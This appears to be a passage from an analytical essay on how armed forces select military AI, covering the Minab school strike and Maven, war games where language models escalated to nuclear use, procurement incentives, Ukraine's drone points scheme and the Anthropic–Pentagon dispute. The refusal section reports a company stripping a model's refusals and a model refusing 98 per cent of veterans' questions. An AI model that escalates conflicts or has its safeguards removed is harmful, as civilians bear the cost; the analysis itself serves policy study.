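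People had missed several chances to correct the label. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that software could have prevented the disaster by comparing satellite images or searching the internet.

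Later reporting gives Maven a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation whose sources said that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Defense One (2026) also concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it.

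These accounts are compatible. People created the false label and failed to remove it, and the software may have helped it lead to a strike before anyone checked it. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so how much Maven contributed is still unknown.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. The mission called this reckless, not merely negligent. Keaten's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the mission as describing the crime as "launching indiscriminate attacks", although the weapon was a precise cruise missile.

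The strike added nothing to B and a great deal to H. But according to The Decoder, Maven suggested about 1,000 targets that day. If those targets were equally valuable, wasting one reduced the day's effect by about 0.1 per cent. A force that judged its targeting software only by military results would hardly notice the loss.

The American military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). But it had fewer people assigned to prevent such harm, because the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission, ProPublica reports.

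Central Command kept Maven and made dozens of changes to it with the Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) says that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. This is some evidence that notorious civilian deaths can lead a military to improve a system, though the changes also save missiles. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time people have to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

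### Escalation

In the best-known story of an AI weapon turning on its operator, a simulated drone kills the operator for interfering with its mission. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told the story in 2023 and later explained that it was a thought experiment.

Better evidence about escalation comes from war games played by language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, the leaders chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

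In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, three models that newer ones have since surpassed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. When one side used such a weapon, the other de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time, so escalation in the games rarely achieved its purpose.

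Human players may also be more reckless in a war game, where nobody dies, than in office, so the results need a human comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. They found that the experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular choices.

An adviser that leads its user into an unwanted war raises both L and H. The user may not notice this tendency in time, because bad advice can look like firmness until the other side responds. Use alone is also unlikely to eliminate the failure, because a government may face one nuclear crisis in decades, while a drone unit sees the results of many attacks a day.

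### Refusal

A model that refuses a legitimate order is useless when its user needs it, and the user knows immediately. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds military language models, tested 31 public models on questions written by army veterans. The worst model refused 98 per cent of the questions.

EdgeRunner then altered a military model to suppress its refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent. The company sells such models, so it has an interest in the result. But if the loss in performance is that small, a military user has a strong reason to remove refusals. AI companies' limits on military use have already led to contract disputes.

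Some refusals are valuable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. A model that refuses to help fire on a crowd protects people whom a brutal commander wants to kill. A user who removes all refusals loses the valuable ones along with the mistaken ones, and will notice only the benefit until the model carries out an unwise order.

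### Arkin's case for better machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller list his six reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and look again where a frightened soldier would shoot. It could have better sensors, is free of hatred and exhaustion, and does not ignore facts that contradict its expectations. It can combine information faster than a person can. It could also report crimes committed by the soldiers it works alongside.

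Soldiers make many mistakes. Trabucco and Heller cite figures showing that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the Americans lost. They also cite an experiment in which people holding guns were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. A soldier or a machine has to recognise clothes, tools and activity to tell women cutting grass with sickles from fighters digging a trench. Trabucco and Heller think machines may eventually do this better than soldiers in some situations, but they say nobody has made the systematic comparison needed to find out.

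Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they mistook it for an attacking fighter. This is a standard example of people seeing what they expect, but *Machine Failing* lists it among accidents that software development decisions contributed to.

Arkin's argument depends on good recognition and on a user who is willing to lose machines in order to check targets. A force that buys cheap drones to save money or outnumber the enemy may not be. The number of strikes also matters. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per strike but lets an army strike four times as often, the total number of mistakes doubles. Albergotti raises a similar worry about deadly errors at scale.

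A failure to recognize civilians hurts the user only if the user also wants to spare them. A UN commission concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, whom they could see on their screens. Better recognition of civilians would only have helped these operators find more victims.

### Blanchard's forecast, twelve years on

In 2014 Blanchard reported great scepticism that purely autonomous weapons would bring an advantage "even in the battle spaces twenty or more years in the future". Twelve years later, countries are in a race despite that scepticism. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Trabucco and Heller report heavy Chinese spending on drone swarms, and Russia and Ukraine now change their drones every few months to keep up with each other.

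When he wrote, armed forces already had missile defences such as Patriot and, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out, munitions like Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars. But his forecast was about weapons that would have to tell civilians from fighters, and it was more accurate for those. Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine attack a target that a person has chosen. According to Trabucco and Heller, a person normally supervises the missions of even Russia's Lancet, which can circle an area and attack without human intervention.

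Blanchard was wrong about the race but partly right about the limits of machine judgement. Armies found many uses for autonomy that did not depend on that judgement, and Human Rights Watch was right that speed and numbers would attract them. Blanchard's article did not consider systems like Maven, which leave the decision to a person but greatly shorten the time for making it.

### Gas, submarines and mines as precedents

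An AI weapon that attacks its user's own side is like poison gas in that it quickly harms the user's troops, which gives the user a strong reason to control it. Armies changed how they used gas and the Patriot missile system but kept both. They would probably also change how they used a drone that ignored its orders and attacked at random, or drop it if no change worked.

Hurried targeting that kills civilians resembles submarine warfare. A submarine captain who stopped a ship to check it gave up much of his advantage, and so does an officer who spends half an hour checking each name on a target list. In both cases, the attacker suffers little for the harm unless someone powerful acts for the victims. Escalation resembles the German submarine campaign of 1917, which met its target for sinkings but brought the United States into the war.

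Drones that search for their own targets resemble mines. They are most useful where nobody can stay in contact with them and the user's own troops will not go, and they may attack whoever is there. A drone's battery soon runs out, which limits the danger unless its warhead is left unexploded. The outdated label on the Minab school posed a similar lasting danger, because it remained in the database for years after the building stopped being part of the base.

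Missing the target hurts the user as well as any bystanders, as it did with the inaccurate bombs, so the user has good reason to fix it. Refusal has no counterpart among the older weapons. It is the only one of the five failures that can protect civilians from the user, but it is also among the easiest for the user to notice and remove.

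## How armed forces choose AI systems, and what that rewards

Armed forces select against a fault when they reject weapons that have it, whether in testing, buying or use. They can do this only where somebody measures the fault, and different things are measured at each stage of a weapon's life.

| Step | What the buyer usually measures | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
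| Requirement | Range, speed, numbers, price | A design that does not suit the mission | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Test | Hits, breakdowns, resistance to jamming | Frequent misses, frequent attacks on friendly forces, refusals | Rare errors, new decoys, harm to civilians |
| Legal review | Whether the intended use can be lawful | A weapon that nobody can aim or limit | Careless use, outdated data |
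| Purchase | Effect for the money | Poor value | Costs that fall on other people |
| Combat use | Confirmed hits, own losses | Misses, friendly fire | Good decoys, civilians recorded as fighters |
| Renewal | Users' experience, rival products | Whatever users complained about | Whatever nobody recorded |

The American rules are the easiest to study because the United States publishes many of them. The main ones are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the department now also uses the name Department of War.

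### Requirement and test

The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command show what one large buyer wants. Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Its approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and keep up combat power "while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy lose or spend more than the user does, so the mission is about B and C. The mission does not mention civilians, but it is only one sentence, and the directive also applies to the weapons the command will use.

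Directive 3000.09 also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for instructions. This requirement is meant to prevent the weapon from acting against its commander's intent, which hurts the user.

The directive is less demanding about civilians. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. This includes civilian harm beyond what the law, the orders in force and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully accepts 15 civilian deaths and the weapon causes 15, it has worked as intended. The directive also says that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

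Testers then have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They can measure a hit rate of 70 per cent quite well with a few dozen shots, but rare errors are much harder to rule out. If a weapon makes a certain mistake with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no mistake in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone attacks friendly vehicles less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers therefore need about 3,000 encounters without such an attack. They may have to start again if a software update changes how the drone recognises vehicles.

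Civilian harm is even harder to test for, because a firing range has no civilians on it. Testers have to use dummies, recorded images or simulations, and the results depend on how well these imitate a real town. Faults of every kind are also harder to find without practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly, which GAO found largely missing from the Pentagon's testing policies for its main purchasing routes.

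### Approval and legal review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three senior officials again before the forces use them. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

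Many systems do not need the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which would cover most of the AI-guided drones flown in Ukraine. It also exempts supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases, ships and vehicles, if they fire only at equipment, not people. A missile defence like Patriot can qualify, although Patriot has killed allied airmen. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

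The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so a program like Maven, which recommends targets but fires nothing, appears to fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need an update. However its terms are defined, a rule that applies at the moment of firing will miss errors made while officers are drawing up the target list.

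In the legal review, government lawyers ask whether the forces could lawfully use the weapon as intended. This is the one step at which civilian harm can stop a purchase even if it does not disadvantage the forces themselves. But the lawyers depend on the testers for their facts, and they review only a design and a plan for its use, so they cannot foresee that in ten years a database will label a school as a naval building, or that an officer will spend 20 seconds on each name.

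The military lawyers who review weapons work for the armed forces that buy them. In February 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the president's orders. The dismissals give military lawyers a reason to hesitate before rejecting a weapon that the leadership wants, though they do not prove that later reviews were lax.

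### Two systems and one buyer

Suppose that two systems have passed every review and a buyer must choose between them. All the figures in this example are invented.

| System | B | L | H | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 55 − 10s |
| Crude | 90 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 − 60s |
| Crude, more dangerous to its own side | 90 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50 − 60s |

The crude system has the higher value whenever s is below 0.1, even though it harms six times as many civilians as the careful one, does less to the enemy and does more damage to its own side. The careful system costs 20 more, and its better military performance offsets only 15 of that. It also avoids 50 units of civilian harm, but at least a tenth of that harm would have to come back to the buyer to cover the remaining 5 and make the careful system worth its price.

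If L, the harm to the user's own side, rises from 10 to 20 for the crude system, that system loses at every s of zero or more. If H, the harm to civilians, rises by 10 instead, from 60 to 70, the crude system still wins whenever s is below about 0.083. The user counts the extra harm to its own side in full, as 10, but counts the extra harm to civilians as 10s, which is 0.5 when s is 0.05. At that s, a fault that harms the user matters twenty times as much to the buyer as one that does equal harm to civilians.

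A manufacturer can therefore sell protection for civilians more easily as part of a better weapon than on its own. Suppose a company offered the crude system's owner an add-on that did nothing except cut H by 50, at a price of 20. It would be worth buying only if s were above 0.4. The careful system makes the same cut but is worth buying when s is as low as 0.1, because it is also more accurate and safer for its own side.

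The buyer may also misjudge s, or never measure H. A buyer who ignores H acts as if s were zero and chooses the crude system because it scores 60 to the careful one's 55. If s is actually 0.3, the crude system is worth 42 and the careful one 52. The buyer has made a military mistake as well as a moral one, and may never discover it, because a comparison of drones does not include angry villagers and lost allies.

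A fixed limit on H avoids this problem, though somebody would still have to measure H. If the law or the buyer's own rules set a maximum of 30, the crude system would be disqualified whatever the value of s.

### Points for hits

In Ukraine, combat results influence purchases unusually quickly and explicitly. In 2024 the country's digital ministry began a scheme called the Army of Drones bonus. A drone unit uploads video of a strike, analysts check it, and the unit receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1.

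*Politico* reported in April 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points, damaging one earned 20, and killing a soldier earned six. By November, according to the *Guardian*, killing a soldier earned 12 points, and capturing one with the help of a drone earned 120. About 400 units were taking part, and their strikes had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September.

The scheme rewards drones that hit their targets. Successful units get more equipment and choose the models themselves, so they soon stop ordering from a manufacturer whose drones lose their signal. A central purchasing office might need years to discover the same problem. Units also have a reason to film their attacks and submit the footage, which gives the ministry far better records of what works than most armies have had.

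Changes in the tariff appear to change how units behave. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, said that the number of Russian soldiers killed doubled within a month after the ministry raised the reward for each from two points to six. As the scheme's sponsor, he had an interest in its success. Units may have switched from tanks to soldiers to earn more points. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone has a 30 per cent chance of killing a soldier and a 4 per cent chance of destroying a tank. Attacking tanks would earn an average of 1.6 points per drone, while attacking soldiers would earn 0.6 at the old rate and 1.8 at the new one. Switching would increase the number of soldiers killed even if units became no better at fighting. Units may also have started filming deaths they had not bothered to report before.

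If soldiers on foot had become the greater threat, switching targets was what the ministry wanted. The danger is that units will pursue points even when doing so doesn't serve the ministry's aim. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The BBC reported in July 2025 that some soldiers complained of units quarrelling over who had made a kill and attacking already disabled vehicles to collect more points. A crew that frightens a supply truck into turning back may help its side as much as one that burns the truck, but it has less to show on video.

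This scheme poses less danger to civilians than it would elsewhere, because few remain near the front line. It reportedly awards points for hitting Russian soldiers and equipment, so a mistaken attack on a civilian should earn nothing. But a miss also earns nothing, so a crew that cared only about points would treat the two outcomes alike and would attack someone who might be a civilian whenever it had a drone to spare.

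The reward for prisoners shows that a score can also favour restraint. A capture earns 120 points and a kill earns 12, so a unit can expect more points from attempting a capture whenever its chance of success is more than a tenth of its chance of killing the soldier. A ministry could also deduct points for harming civilians, setting s in the sum for its own units instead of waiting for the enemy, allies or villagers to impose it. But the ministry relies on the units for its evidence, and a crew that expected to lose points would have a reason not to send in the video.

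### Buying again

Good records are most useful at renewal, when the buyer decides whether to order more. GAO found that the Pentagon and other American agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without such records, a buyer depends on what users remember and report, which will rarely include harm to civilians.

Directive 3000.09 is meant to fill some of this gap. It calls for monitoring after a weapon enters service, and for a new senior review if its software, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is reasonable for a weapon that stays much the same for years, but hard to apply to drones that change every few months. Officials who counted small updates as substantial would be reviewing constantly, but if they counted only large ones, a series of small updates could turn the weapon into something they never approved.

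### American policy since 2025

The Pentagon's leaders think that caution has done too much harm. When a good weapon arrives a year late, soldiers go without it for that year, and some may die as a result. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered officials to remove "blockers", including "responsible AI" and ethical considerations.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security and replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to make the best commercial models available without delay. It also requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable and controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It lists precise operations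 that spare civilians among the benefits of AI.

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Public sources do not make clear whether it met the deadline. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a hurried update would shorten testing, and wrote to Hegseth about risks to American troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether enemies could provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also asked what would protect civilians in the countries that host American forces. In most of these questions he appeals to the buyer's self-interest, in other words to L and a positive s.

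The offices that look for faults have meanwhile shrunk or struggled. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half, to 46 people, and called some of its work redundant. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast purchasing route. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

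Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, describes a GAO audit of the Pentagon's office for responsible AI. The office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished that April. The responsible AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so the problems began before the present administration took office. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that officials admitted AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the guidelines.

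Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", which is close to Blanchard's view. This is true of tests that show whether a system hits its target or obeys. It is not true of the Pentagon's civilian protection staff, whom the department also cut, because their job was to find and reduce harm that a commander could otherwise ignore. If nobody does that job, s is likely to fall in practice, because fewer people will connect a death with the system that helped cause it.

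Congress has moved towards more oversight of autonomous weapons without opposing them. A section of the 2026 defence act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, deals with telling Congress about waivers of the senior review. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved wider rules in its draft of the next year's act, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, require ways for operators to intervene, and have each system record how it selected its targets. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill would ban. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

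The most useful proposal for selection may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An error that happens once in 20,000 flights looks like bad luck to the unit involved, but ten units that pool their reports may see a pattern. The record would help civilians only if someone entered their deaths as failures, and many would not count under the directive's present definition. The draft had not settled this by late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for strong limits in the final act.

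### China's narrower ban

China has taken a different approach, at least in public. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal weapons that operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn to go beyond what people expect of them. China would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to the law of war.

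The paper seems to imply that a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban. If so, an army would lose almost nothing useful, because no commander wants a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks anyone, including the commander's own troops. The ban would prohibit weapons that already have a very high L and still allow a drone that obeys orders perfectly but cannot recognise a civilian. This is a good example of the pattern Watts found, in which states give up what they don't value.

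The American directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, but it sets out who must test and approve each one. China publishes little about how its armed forces test and approve these weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether its internal rules are stricter or looser. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

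### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic, an American AI company, because of limits the company had placed on its language model, Claude. Claude was the first of the leading models to run on classified government networks. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* values the partnership at $200 million.

Anthropic's terms barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the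 government had mainly used against foreign adversaries, and on 6 March the department ordered the removal of its products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law.

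On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials who served under presidents of both parties supported the request and called the security rationale a pretext (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

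The Pentagon considered the limits a defect because a tool that its maker can restrict may be unavailable when a commander needs it, which lowers B. NSPM-11 generalizes this reasoning by requiring that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. There is also a constitutional argument. Voters choose the government, Congress and the courts set its limits, and a company that sells to the military has no comparable authority to decide how the country fights. The department said it did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier dictate the terms.

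Anthropic saw the limits as a safeguard. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He was predicting high L and high H, and his argument resembles Blanchard's. The limit on surveillance instead concerns the rights of the buyer's own citizens, which are not part of the sum. The company feared that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data about them. If so, a promise to do only what is lawful would give them little protection.

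The limit on Claude-based autonomous weapons deprives the military of something useful only if Amodei is wrong about reliability, or becomes wrong as models improve. If he is right, such weapons should fail the Pentagon's own tests anyway. The limit matters most when testing is poor, because it may then stop a bad weapon that the testers approved. But it applies however well a weapon performs, and a commander cannot be sure how the company will interpret it in an emergency.

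The dispute has given other AI companies a commercial reason to avoid such limits. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes two former Pentagon officials who trace this order to the Anthropic case. The dispute also affects private buyers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that military contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

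The government makes exceptions for products it badly wants. NSPM-11 lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year. Freedberg reports that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was using Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model while the Pentagon was removing Claude.
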